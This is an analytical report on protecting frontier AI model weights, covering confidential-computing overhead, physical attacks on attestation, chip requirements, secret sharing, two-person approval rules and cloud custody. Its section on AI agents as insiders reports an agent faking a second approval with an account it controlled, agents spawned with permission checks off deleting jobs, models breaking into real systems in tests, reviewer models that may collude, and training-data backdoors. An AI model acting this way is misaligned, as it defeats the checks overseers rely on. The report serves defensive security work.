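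In confidential mode, standard software also loses time because the GPU has to wait while each new token is copied back to the main processor. Without protection, the GPU starts its next step during the copying. Engineers can avoid the wait by installing software changes that Nvidia has developed.

Traffic between chips is harder to speed up. With encryption, the GPUs combined their results about 10% more slowly. This slows training most, because the chips exchange data constantly, but it can also slow responses to requests, depending on how engineers divide the model. When several chips shared the work within each layer of the 229-billion-weight model, the performance loss grew from 9% to 14.5% as the input grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. In a 397-billion-weight model that avoided much of this sharing, the loss fell from 11% to 2% as the input grew. Both tests left some optimisations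 off, so a working service should do better.

The H100 results probably better reflect what a team gets without much tuning. Wang and colleagues also found that users waited 22 to 28% longer for the first token, and advise keeping 15 to 25% more capacity in reserve as a starting point. A lab with 100,000 chips would need to buy about 3,100 more to make up for a 3% loss, or about 20,500 more for a 17% loss.

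Loading a model takes much longer in confidential mode. At the speeds Asad and Grunseid measured in one test, filling a B200 with 180 gigabytes of weights takes about 51 seconds instead of 3.5. The delay hardly matters to a service that runs one model for weeks, but it matters more to one that keeps switching models. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Martínez Ibarra and colleagues, who found that switching was slower in confidential mode.

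These figures don't establish how much protection would slow a frontier lab's models. Asad and Grunseid work for the company Confidential.ai and tested a single server, while the largest models may need several. They didn't measure how long attestation takes or the traffic between servers. Wang and colleagues ran their tests without Secure Boot, which checks a machine's software as it starts. Still, the results for the 229-billion-weight model suggest that speed is no longer a good reason to run a large model unprotected.

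### Physical attacks on server memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on confidential computing. All three target the memory of the server's main processor, and none reads weights directly from a GPU. They still matter for weights because the key service relies on the processor's report.

| Attack | Products affected | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
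|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR4 memory | About $50 | Protected data, an Intel key used in attestation, and a way past AMD's attestation |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, on servers with DDR4 memory | Up to about $1,000 | An Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, forged reports, and signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |

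Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. KU Leuven put the device's cost at less than 50 euros, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack affects all systems that use DDR4, an older generation of server memory. According to a summary of the team's conference talk, reposted by cysecstream (2026), the device got past defences that Intel and AMD introduced after the team's earlier attack.

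Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the equipment for both attacks at $50 to $1,000. Some of the WireTap researchers then extended the work to DDR5, the memory in newer servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report that earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, and that they built theirs for less than $1,000 with second-hand parts.

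Chuang and colleagues extracted a key from a fully updated Intel processor with Intel's highest trust status. The key let them sign attestation reports for unprotected machines. They also presented a genuine report from an Nvidia GPU in another computer as if it came from their own. With both reports, they passed Nvidia's attestation while running a language model application without any protection. An attacker who used this method against a lab's key service could receive the key that decrypts the weights.

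TEE.fail uses cheap equipment, but according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the attack, which takes about three minutes, also requires control of the kernel, the core of the server's operating system. An outsider would find that control hard to get, but a data centre technician working with an administrator might not, and anyone who owns a server already has both physical access and control of the kernel.

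Intel and AMD don't intend to fix these flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD plans no mitigation for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated an update can't correct the memory encryption in current processors, and they expect the weakness to last for the foreseeable future.

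The chipmakers have a reasonable argument, because they designed these systems for data centres where the operator keeps strangers away from the servers. But many customers buy confidential computing because they don't want to trust the operator. A lab can use it to keep its weights from a cloud company's software and most of its administrators, but it would be unwise to rely on it against a state that can recruit a technician.

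Other flaws can be exploited without opening a server. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk includes HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights through a side channel, and a flaw Google found in 2025 in how AMD processors checked updates. Chipmakers can sometimes fix such flaws. AMD's Zen 5 processors include a defence against a group of software attacks, but Chuang and colleagues showed that it doesn't stop someone with physical access.

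In 2026, researchers published several attacks on GPUs. *GPUBreach* (2026) gains privileges that a program should not have by using Rowhammer, a technique in which repeated access to one part of a memory chip changes data in a neighbouring part. *PAGE404* (2026) describes another way to break the isolation between programs on a GPU, and cites a Rowhammer attack on GPUs with error correction, which many people had expected to help against such attacks. Breaking ordinary isolation does not necessarily break confidential mode, but confidential mode leaves the weights unencrypted in GPU memory, so a lab has reason to follow this work closely.

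### Why a stolen attestation key resembles a stolen CA key

A certificate authority (CA) signs statements about which keys belong to which websites, and an attestation key is used to sign statements about a machine and its software. A remote computer accepts either kind of statement if its signature is valid, so a thief who has the signing key can make false statements that the computer will accept.

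The key that Chuang and colleagues took is most like a CA's issuing key. Intel's root key authenticates each processor's certification key, which in turn authenticates the attestation keys that sign reports. With one processor's certification key, the researchers could create their own attestation keys. Intel can revoke a stolen certification key without replacing its root key, just as a CA can replace an issuing key. However, Intel first has to learn of the theft, and the thief can buy another processor and repeat the attack.

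Revocation also comes too late if a key service has already accepted a forged report, because the attacker can decrypt the weights within minutes.

A lab can make a stolen key much less useful by accepting reports only from processors on its own list. A key taken from a second-hand server then won't work, so the attacker has to open one of the lab's own. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting such lists or requiring evidence that a machine is in a secure data centre. A lab should also record which GPUs belong to which processor, because the researchers successfully used a report from a GPU elsewhere. A list is easier to maintain for servers the lab owns than for rented ones that change daily.

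A list of approved chips offers no protection against someone who can calculate a private key from a public one. The cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 have made this possibility more serious.

### What SL5 demands of AI chips

Thiergart and colleagues want a chip to protect weights even when an attacker controls the server, taps the connections between chips, or attacks the hardware itself. Weights would arrive encrypted, and only the AI chip would decrypt them. Their draft standard for SL5 compares these requirements with current products, using Nvidia's Blackwell as an example.

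| Demand on the AI chip | Attack it should stop | Present position |
|---|---|---|
| An identity key built in at manufacture, and signed reports that don't depend on the server | Passing off another machine as a genuine chip | Nvidia GPUs sign reports, but the lab also needs a valid report from the server's processor |
| Control over its own memory, with no way for the server to override it | Reading the weights from a compromised server | On Blackwell, this depends on the main processor's protected area |
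| Encrypted links to other AI chips | Tapping the connections | Available between linked Blackwell chips, but not over the network between racks |
| Tamper protection wherever readable weights exist, including the memory and the computing cores | Probing or altering the chip | Chipmakers exclude physical attacks, and GPU memory holds the weights unencrypted |
| A signature check on every program, and limits on how programs can be combined | Running code that copies out the weights | On Blackwell, code checking depends on the main processor, and nothing limits combinations |

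Blackwell's dependence on the main processor is the most serious gap after the 2025 attacks. An attacker who defeats an Intel or AMD processor can undermine the protection of the GPU next to it, even if the GPU has no flaw. With a chip that controlled its own memory and checked its own programs, a lab would no longer have to trust the processor.

Ascend-CC, published in 2024, is a research design for such a chip. It gives the AI chip control over its own memory, and the chip's built-in software verifies that tasks run in an approved order. Thiergart and colleagues consider this a promising way to stop an attacker from combining harmless operations to extract weights. They also suggest merging many small GPU programs into a few large ones that engineers have checked for leaks. A lab could do this without a new chip, but it would take more engineering work and make the software harder to change.

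In 2024, OpenAI similarly asked for each GPU to have its own cryptographic identity so that a lab could encrypt weights for particular chips. A stolen file would be useless on other hardware, and a compromised server could pass the weights along but not read them. OpenAI described confidential computing on GPUs as still nascent and warned that success was "far from given".

Tamper protection may be the hardest of these demands to meet. A rack of AI chips would be hard to seal the way an HSM is sealed, because it uses more than 100 kilowatts, needs pipes for cooling liquid, and requires regular repairs. Engineers would have to either protect the individual chips and their memory or seal whole racks and break the seal for each repair.

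However, false alarms would do less damage than with an HSM. A GPU that erases its weights loses only one of many copies, and the lab can reload them from encrypted storage after checking the machine. The chip could therefore react to much weaker signs of tampering, if the service had enough spare machines.

Thiergart and colleagues warn that chip features take years to develop, so labs must request them while a chip is still being designed. They leave open whether suitable chips will be available in time for their target of 2028 or 2029. They also want anti-tamper measures in the factory, because a backdoor added during manufacture could bypass all the other protections.

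### Scrambling the layout of the weights

Labs can take smaller steps with the chips they have. Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM for an attacker who can copy a GPU's memory but doesn't control the software running the model. That software normally stores the weights in long, orderly blocks, which makes a copy easy to interpret. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters the weights over the memory in two-megabyte pieces, which it can move later. It also adds meaningless traffic to the connection between the processor and the GPU to slow anyone copying data through it.

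Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. Normally, more than 90% of a model's memory was in continuous stretches, but CloakLM reduced that share to below 3%. When they tried to rebuild models from copied memory, they recovered up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours without CloakLM, but couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time with it. Scattering the weights took between 1.5 and 3 seconds and didn't slow the models' answers.

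CloakLM makes theft harder but doesn't keep the weights secret, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. The individual values are still readable, and a thief can keep the copy and spend years trying to put the pieces in order. A model with 8 billion weights fills about 8,000 pieces, far too many to try in every order. But neighbouring pieces may have statistical similarities, which encryption would hide, and a better attack might use them to find the order without trying every possibility.

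An attacker who can read the table that records where each piece is also doesn't need to work out how the pieces fit together. CloakLM therefore offers little protection against someone who has taken over the server's operating system. It is most useful alongside confidential mode, where it would hinder an attacker who gets past the access controls on GPU memory. It would have made no difference to TEE.fail, in which a key service could send the key to the attacker's own machine.

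### Computing on encrypted or divided weights

Cryptography offers a way to run a model on a machine that never has the readable weights. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without the key. Tinfoil (2025) describes it in a discussion of how to hide users' conversations from an AI company. To protect weights instead, the lab would encrypt the model and send it to an untrusted server, which would calculate an encrypted answer that only the holder of the key could read.

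Secret sharing divides the weights between two or more operators instead. Suppose one weight is 7. The lab picks a random number, say 100, and gives it to operator A, then gives operator B the difference, −93. To multiply the weight by 3, A calculates 300 and B calculates −279, and the two results add up to 21. Neither share reveals the weight on its own if the lab chooses the random numbers properly.

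In a real system, the operators also have to keep the result of each step in shares, because an operator who saw both the input, 3, and the result, 21, could work out the weight by division. Each operator can do additions on its own, but the operators have to exchange messages to multiply two shared numbers or apply the more complicated functions between a model's layers. If the operators combine their shares, they can recover the whole model, so the lab has to choose operators that are unlikely to collude or all be hacked.

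Both methods are far too slow for a frontier model. According to a 2023 paper, a secret-sharing system called PUMA took about five minutes to produce one token with a model of 7 billion weights. In Asad and Grunseid's test, an unprotected B200 took about 4.5 milliseconds per token with a slightly larger model, while answering eight requests at once. PUMA was more than 60,000 times slower, but it used older and less specialised hardware, so the comparison is rough. Even if better methods and chips made secret sharing a thousand times faster, each answer would still take about 60 times as long.

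## How far do shared approvals protect against insiders?

Current chips can't hide a model's weights from everyone who works with the servers, so a lab also has to limit what any one person can do. Under a shared approval rule, at least two authorised people must agree before a system carries out a sensitive action. The rule works well against one dishonest employee or one stolen account, but much less well if hundreds of people can give the approval, the approvers all rely on the same software, or a thief can reach the weights by a route that needs no approval.

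### Approval rules in software and in cryptography

Most companies enforce approval rules with software. An engineer asks for access to a file, a colleague clicks "approve", and an access control program opens the file once it finds a record of both steps. An administrator who can edit those records can add an approval that nobody gave, create a second account to approve their own request, or switch the rule off. An administrator of the storage servers may be able to copy the file without using the program.

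The lab can enforce the rule with cryptography by encrypting the weights and splitting the decryption key among several people. An administrator can still delete the files or block a request, but can't produce the missing parts of the key by editing a database.

A hardware security module (HSM) offers a level of protection between these two. The device holds the whole key, and its built-in software uses the key only after counting enough custodians' smartcards, as in IANA's ceremonies for the internet's root key. Ordinary administrators can't change that software, so an attacker has to find a flaw in the device or obtain enough cards.

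### Dividing a key with secret sharing

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret so that any M of N people can recover it, but any smaller group learns nothing about it. The simplest version works because two points determine a straight line and one point does not.

Suppose the secret is 42, and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The lab picks a random slope, say 15, and calculates points on the line f(x) = 42 + 15x. Custodian 1 receives f(1) = 57, custodian 2 receives f(2) = 72, and custodian 3 receives f(3) = 87. If custodians 1 and 3 combine their shares, they find that the line rises by 30 over two steps, or 15 per step. Subtracting 15 from 57 gives the secret, 42.

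Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number, as a clock wraps around at 12. If the prime is 97, the shares in the example stay the same because they are all smaller than 97. For the custodian with 57, each secret from 0 to 96 then fits exactly one slope. Every secret is still equally likely, so the custodian learns nothing about the secret from that share alone.

For a larger quorum, the lab replaces the line with a curve that has more random terms:

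f(x) = S + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₘ₋₁xᵐ⁻¹ (mod p)

Here S is the secret, p is the prime, m is the number of custodians required, and the lab chooses each coefficient a at random. A 3-of-7 rule uses a parabola because it takes three points to determine a parabola.

Each share is as long as the secret. Dividing a two-terabyte model among seven people would produce 14 terabytes of shares, so a lab would divide the 32-byte master key instead. When a custodian leaves, the lab can draw a new curve through the same key and issue new shares, which can't be combined with the old ones. The remaining custodians then have to destroy their old shares, because a quorum of those would still reveal the key.

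Shamir's method is vulnerable when the key is used, because the custodians enter their shares into one machine, which then holds the whole key. Malicious software on that machine could keep a copy, allowing a thief to use the key without the custodians.

Threshold cryptography avoids this by never assembling the key. Each custodian's device calculates with its own share and sends only the result. Suppose the custodians in the example want to multiply the secret by 2. Custodian 1 sends 114 and custodian 3 sends 174. The formula that recovers the secret from their shares, (3 × f(1) − f(3)) / 2, then gives (342 − 174) / 2 = 84, which is twice 42. Anyone could divide 84 by 2 to find the secret, so real schemes use calculations that are extremely hard to reverse. The custodians can also create the key jointly, so that no machine ever has all of it.

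Threshold schemes for decryption and signatures exist for several of today's public-key methods, but those for post-quantum methods are less mature. All of these schemes protect only the master key, not the data key, which a server needs in full to decrypt the weights.

### How likely is a corrupt quorum?

Let p be the chance that any one custodian is corrupt, meaning willing or forced to help a thief. If the custodians are independent, the chance that at least M of N are corrupt is

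P = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = M to N

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from N. With seven custodians and p = 5%, there is a 69.8% chance that none is corrupt, a 25.7% chance that one is, and a 4.1% chance that two are. That leaves about 0.4% for three or more, which is enough to defeat a 3-of-7 rule.

The last column of the table shows the chance that the lab can't assemble a quorum on a given day if each custodian has a 10% chance of being unavailable.

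| Rule | Chance that each custodian is corrupt | Chance of a corrupt quorum | Chance of no quorum that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 5% | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| 5 of 7 | 5% | 0.0006% | 2.6% |
| 7 of 7 | 5% | Less than one in a billion | 52% |
| 2 of 5 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 2 of 200 | 1% | 60% | Practically zero |
| 8 of 200 | 1% | 0.1% | Practically zero |

A lab could use "two-person control" to describe a rule that requires approval from any 2 of 5 people or any 2 of 200, but the larger group is about 600 times more likely to contain two corrupt members. To make a pool of 200 approvers as safe as the 2-of-5 rule, the lab would have to require eight approvals for every request. These figures assume illustrative rates of individual corruption, since nobody knows the true rate at a frontier lab, but the size of the pool matters at any plausible rate.

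A corrupt pair also has to work together. Two people who are selling secrets to different buyers may never discover each other, but an intelligence service that has recruited both can introduce them. The lab can make cooperation harder by choosing the approver at random. Suppose a corrupt employee at a lab of 200 people wants an accomplice to approve a request. There is an 86% chance that at least one of the other 199 is also corrupt, and an employee who can choose the approver could choose that person. If the system chooses at random, the chance that it picks a corrupt approver is 1%. The employee could keep cancelling requests until the system picks an accomplice, so the lab should investigate anyone who cancels often.

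Large quorums protect better against theft but make it easier to lock the lab out. Under a 5-of-7 rule, any three custodians can stop the lab from using the key by refusing, resigning or losing their cards. Under a 3-of-7 rule, it takes five. Many organisations therefore create an emergency account that bypasses the normal rule. A thief will look for that account first, so the lab should keep the account's credentials sealed and alert several people whenever somebody uses it.

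### When the custodians fail together

The formula applies only if custodians are corrupted independently of one another. Suppose a 2-of-5 rule is in place and the chance that at least two custodians are corrupt is 0.1%, but all five use the same approval program, which has a 2% chance of being compromised. The chance of failure is then 1 − 0.999 × 0.98, or about 2.1%. Adding more custodians who use the same program would hardly change it.

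If two approvers report to the same executive, who tells them both that a release is urgent, their approvals amount to one decision. A government can threaten the relatives of several custodians, or order everyone in its territory to cooperate. A lab gets more protection from custodians who work in different departments, answer to different executives and live in different countries. Having custodians in different countries may conflict with rules that restrict access by nationality.

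The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025 was a failure of this kind. Bybit kept much of its ether, a cryptocurrency, in a wallet that needed signatures from several people. The blockchain enforced this rule, so no administrator at Bybit could waive it. The signers prepared transactions on a website run by the company Safe. Hackers, whom the FBI identified as North Korean, took over a Safe developer's computer and changed the website's code so that it would behave differently for Bybit.

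When Bybit's staff made a routine transfer, the website showed the expected amount and destination, but the transaction they signed gave the hackers control of the wallet, which the hackers then emptied. Every signature was genuine, and the cryptography worked as designed. The signers also had separate hardware devices, but these showed the transaction in a form that people could not readily interpret.

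The same trick can fool custodians who approve requests to decrypt weights. Checking the request on separate devices helps only if those devices run different software, ideally from different suppliers, and display the model's name and the destination in plain words. At least one custodian should also confirm the request with the person who made it, through a separate channel.

### Two-person rules in practice

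The American military tightened its rules for key material after John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, sold cryptographic keys to the Soviet Union for more than 17 years. Walker began in the late 1960s and could copy key lists while working alone, which let the Soviet Union read a great deal of encrypted naval traffic. After leaving the Navy, he continued to get keys from a friend with similar access, Jerry Whitworth, and he also recruited his brother and son. The FBI arrested him in May 1985 after a tip from his former wife.

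The rules that followed, known as two-person integrity, require two authorised people to be present whenever anyone handles the most sensitive key material. Safes have two locks, and no one person knows both combinations. These rules would have made Walker's solitary copying much harder. They would have been less effective if he and Whitworth had served in the same unit. Walker's choice of recruits suggests that organisations should not pair friends or relatives.

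Anthropic has a two-person rule for model weights. As the company described it in May 2025, an employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically. The company valued the rule partly because it makes a hacker who takes over one account less likely to reach the weights. The rule also makes monitoring easier, since security staff have fewer periods of legitimate access to watch.

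According to ai.rud.is, two-party approval was still among Anthropic's controls in August 2026, though insiders with access to the systems that process weights remain outside the scope of its protections. The 2025 description doesn't include the number of people who can act as the second party, so outsiders can't place the rule in the table above. It calls the rule an automated system and doesn't mention dividing keys, which suggests that software enforces the rule. Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps for security in general. Any exception for weights would matter more than the normal rule, because a thief will use the easiest route.

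The draft standard for SL5 would require two people to authorize important operations on protected models and the keys that guard them. Thiergart and colleagues leave each lab to list the operations. At least one of the two people must be a custodian at SenL-5, the highest of the draft's five sensitivity levels. A lab may enforce the rule by dividing a key or by using an approval program, but only a divided key would stop a powerful administrator. The draft also repeats advice from NIST, the US standards agency, to consider rotating approval duties, which makes it harder for two people to collude.

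| Level | What the employee agrees to | How the lab checks and monitors them |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Confidentiality and monitoring | A detailed background form, periodic criminal checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs | The same form, with closer monitoring |
| SenL-4 | Also to follow dual authorization and report travel | Interviews with the employee and with references |
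| SenL-5 | Also to follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving | Interviews, and intensive monitoring of their work on the most restricted systems |

A separate rule requires two authorised people to be present at all times in any room from which staff can reach the isolated network, and anyone there below SenL-5 needs a constant escort who has that level. This includes the lab's city offices if researchers use the network there. A lab with 300 such researchers would have to escort most of them all day or raise them all to SenL-5, a level designed for custodians of weights. If everyone with SenL-5 could then approve access to weights, the pool of approvers would be larger than the 200 in the table. The lab can avoid this by clearing researchers to enter the rooms but letting only a short list of named custodians approve access.

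### What vetting can add

Thiergart and colleagues base their background form on the SF-86, which the US government uses for security clearances. A lab would rescreen SenL-1 staff every 18 months and SenL-5 staff every 13. But a private company can use only the sources the law allows, so it can't search intelligence files to find out whether a candidate has met a foreign agent. Employment and privacy laws also limit the questions it may ask. Their draft suggests that governments could help through information-sharing arrangements, new legal powers, and classified contracts, which could bring staff into the official clearance system.

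Government vetting has limits too. Walker held a clearance the whole time he was spying in the Navy. Screening can reveal debts, lies and suspicious contacts, but someone who passes honestly may become corrupt years later, for example if their marriage fails or a foreign service threatens their parents.

A lab has much more control over the number of approvers than over their honesty. If any 2 of 200 people can approve a request and each has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least two are corrupt is 60%. Better vetting that halved each person's risk would lower that chance to 26%. Cutting the list to 20 people without better vetting would lower it to 1.7%. A short list also makes thorough vetting affordable.

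Vetting may be weakest outside the company. About 50,000 people at outside vendors could use Anthropic's models through its platforms for human feedback, and only the vendors had vetted them. The Next Web reports that Anthropic admitted that, before April 2026, someone seeking to misuse the models could probably have got a job at one of these vendors. These workers could send requests to the models but had no access to the weights.

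### Secrets that no one had to approve

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, stole the company's secrets without needing a corrupt colleague. According to American prosecutors, from May 2022 he copied more than 1,000 confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software of its supercomputers, while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. He pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid detection. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

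The charges against Ding concerned designs and software, so a two-person rule for weights would have made no difference, and a lab can't require two people to approve each document an engineer reads. Prosecutors also said that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while he was in China, so that he appeared to be at work. An approver may also grant access as a favour to a colleague they trust.

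The people who used Claude Mythos Preview without authorisation in April 2026 also bypassed any approval of access to weights. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location from information about Anthropic's habits that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks.

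The Next Web reported at the time that Anthropic had no evidence of access beyond the contractor's systems. In August, Anthropic said contractors had had access for about two weeks. It was probably describing the same event, since the limited release began on 7 April, two weeks before Bloomberg's report. In both accounts, the intruders used the model but did not copy its weights.

David Lindner, a security chief at another company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen". Anthropic had given about 40 companies access to the model, and Lindner estimated that thousands of their employees could probably use it. If 3,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of sharing their access, there is a 95% chance that at least one does. A lab that monitors requests and can cut people off can accept that risk for the use of a model, but not for the weights.

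### Approvals that become routine

An approver who sees two requests a month can read each one and call the person who made it, but one who sees 60 a day will probably click "approve" without checking. Suppose a careful approver notices 90% of bad requests and a tired one notices 20%. If two approvers work independently, they would both miss a bad request 1% of the time if careful and 64% of the time if tired.

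Attackers already exploit approval fatigue. In September 2022, a hacker who had an Uber contractor's password triggered repeated login prompts on the contractor's phone. The contractor refused at first but eventually accepted one, which let the hacker into Uber's internal systems.

A lab can reduce the number of requests by having custodians approve each new version of its software instead of every release of a key. It can also occasionally send false requests that approvers should refuse and measure how many they accept, so that it can find a weakness before a thief does.

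Employees will look for ways around a rule that wastes their time. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), a commentary on security inside the labs, recommends that companies survey their staff about how stricter rules would affect their work. This seems sensible for approvals, since an engineer who waits a day for access to a checkpoint has a reason to keep an unapproved copy.

### Deterrence and evidence

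Defenders of shared approvals can reply that the rule doesn't have to stop every corrupt pair, because a dishonest employee has to ask someone to be an accomplice, and that person may report the request. Suppose each colleague has a 1% chance of agreeing, a 50% chance of reporting the request and a 49% chance of refusing quietly. An employee who keeps asking has only about a 2% chance of finding an accomplice before being reported. If the chance of reporting is just 10%, and the chance of agreeing is still 1%, the employee's chance of finding an accomplice first rises to about 9%. A lab therefore benefits from making it easy to report requests and protecting those who do.

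Approvals also leave a record of who asked for the weights, what reason they gave, who agreed and when. After a theft, investigators can start with a few names instead of the whole company, and a would-be thief knows this. The prospect of prison should deter many employees who live near the office and have families there. It is less likely to deter somebody who plans to leave the country, and a person threatened by a foreign intelligence service may fear it more than the police.

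A lab can't revoke stolen weights the way it could revoke a stolen key, so evidence of a theft is less useful and deterrence matters more.

The record of approvals also has to be safe from insiders, so it should go to a separate system that neither the approvers nor the administrators of the weights can change. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) calls for logs that nobody can alter, along with programmes to detect insider threats. A control and its record can fail together. Anthropic discovered that one setting had turned off the biological weapons filters for its vendors' workers for 11 months, and according to ai.rud.is, the same setting also stopped the system from logging what the filters would have flagged.

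### AI agents as insiders

AI agents now write code, run experiments and manage computing jobs inside the labs, often with an employee's credentials. Some of these agents run on models more dangerous than any on the market. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives as examples models without safeguards and models that researchers have trained to misbehave, and argues that labs should assess what each could do as an insider.

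An agent can defeat an approval rule by obtaining a second identity. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested models on a hacking exercise with their normal safeguards off and internet access available. In one run, according to ai.rud.is, an agent hid malicious code inside a genuine fix to a public software project, then used a second account it controlled to fake approval of the change. An approval program that only counts accounts would have treated this as approval by two people. A rule that requires two people therefore needs proof of two people, such as physical security keys that each person has to touch.

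Agents can also lose their restrictions by accident. ai.rud.is describes an incident in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but can't confirm this, because neither the employee's use of AI nor the additional agents were monitored. Staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass.

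A misconfigured environment can have a similar result. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests, after reaching the internet through a mistake in an outside company's test environment.

Even well-behaved agents can overload human approvers with requests. If agents raise the number of requests for weight access from 50 to 500 a week, and each takes five minutes to check, checking them all would take one approver about 42 hours a week. The lab will be tempted to let another AI model give the second approval.

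Two copies of the same model are poor approvers for each other, because a prompt or hidden flaw that misleads one will probably mislead the other. Labs already face a version of this problem when a model helps both write and review code. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude helped review routine changes, particularly to less sensitive files, and The Next Web reports that Claude now writes a large majority of the code the company adds to its products. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that models used to assess other models may collude with them.

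An insider could also corrupt the reviewing model in advance. Banerjee and Aarne cite an Anthropic experiment in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. A two-person rule for reading the weights would not prevent this, so the lab also needs one for changes to the training data, weights and instructions of any model that reviews requests.

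The threat of prison does not deter an AI agent, so the lab has to rely more on prevention and monitoring. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development and to have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". As of the August report, its automated monitoring still did not cover some employees and some work on sensitive clusters.

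A lab can adapt its approval rules for agents without waiting for better monitoring. It can give each agent a separate identity with short-lived credentials. It can also treat an agent's request as coming from the employee who started the agent, so that this employee can't also approve the request. An AI model can still serve as an additional reviewer if it can block requests but not approve them. A faulty or corrupt AI reviewer could then delay the lab's work, but the weights would stay encrypted until enough people had approved the request.

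## Can a lab keep its cloud provider from reading the weights?

Most labs run their models on other companies' machines, and a lab's approval rules don't bind those companies' staff. A lab can stop its cloud provider from reading stored weights by keeping the decryption key elsewhere, but it can't yet reliably protect weights in use, because the provider controls the machines that decrypt them.

### Who controls a rented machine

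When a lab rents a training cluster, it controls its own accounts and the software it installs. The provider controls the building, the network and the technicians who replace faulty parts. It also controls the programs that start each server and the hypervisor, which divides a physical server into virtual machines. Some labs rent whole servers without a hypervisor, which removes one layer of the provider's software. However, the provider's staff can often still restart these servers remotely, or replace their built-in software, through a separate management chip.

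Several companies may share these jobs. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Crusoe built the data centre and Oracle supplies the computing power. Providers also delegate maintenance. Until July 2025, Microsoft had engineers in China help maintain cloud systems for the US Department of Defense. Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, entered the engineers' commands, but many escorts lacked the skill to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft ended the practice after journalists revealed it. A lab that rents machines can't easily find out about such arrangements.

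A lab gives up more control when it sells a model through a cloud platform. Amazon Bedrock, a service for running other companies' models, has a separate deployment account for each model developer in each region, but Amazon's staff own and operate these accounts. After the developer delivers a model, Amazon copies it and the software that runs it into the account, which the developer can't access. This keeps customers' prompts from the developer, but it also prevents the developer from monitoring the machines that hold its weights.

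Google's Vertex AI offers Anthropic's Claude models as a service that Google manages. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its Azure cloud, separately from OpenAI's own service. But when Claude joined Microsoft's Foundry platform in November 2025, Anthropic ran the model on infrastructure it administered, while Microsoft handled access and billing. A model can therefore appear in a provider's catalogue before the provider has its weights.

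OpenAI has less reason to hide its weights from Microsoft as a company, because an agreement the two announced in October 2025 gives Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models, including the weights, until 2032. OpenAI still has to worry about thieves inside Microsoft and about its other cloud providers, which have no such rights.

Public contracts give a rough idea of how many cloud providers might hold a lab's weights. Anthropic has agreed to buy computing power from at least three large providers (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), and OpenAI from at least four (Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon). Google runs its models mainly in its own data centres. The labs don't publish which provider holds which weights, so the number of providers may differ from the number of copies.

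### Five custody options

The table lists the options by how much trust in the provider they require, from most to least. It shows what each kind of attacker at the provider could obtain. "Running weights" are weights that a server has already decrypted.

| Custody option | Rogue technician | Hackers in the provider's systems | Provider's executive | Court order to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
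| The provider holds the keys | Encrypted drives, and perhaps running weights | Stored and running weights | Stored and running weights, with help from staff | Readable weights |
| The lab manages its keys in the provider's HSM | Encrypted drives, and perhaps running weights | Running weights, and stored ones if the HSM accepts the hackers' requests | Running weights, and stored ones if staff alter the key service | Encrypted files, and readable weights if the court can make the provider use the key |
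| The lab holds the keys outside the cloud | Encrypted drives, and perhaps running weights | Running weights, and stored ones if a false request gets past the lab's rules | Running weights, with help from staff | Encrypted files, and perhaps running weights |
| Attested isolation, with the keys outside the cloud | Encrypted drives, and running weights only through a physical attack | Nothing readable, unless the chips or software have a flaw | Running weights, if technicians and administrators attack a server together | Encrypted files, unless the court can order such an attack |
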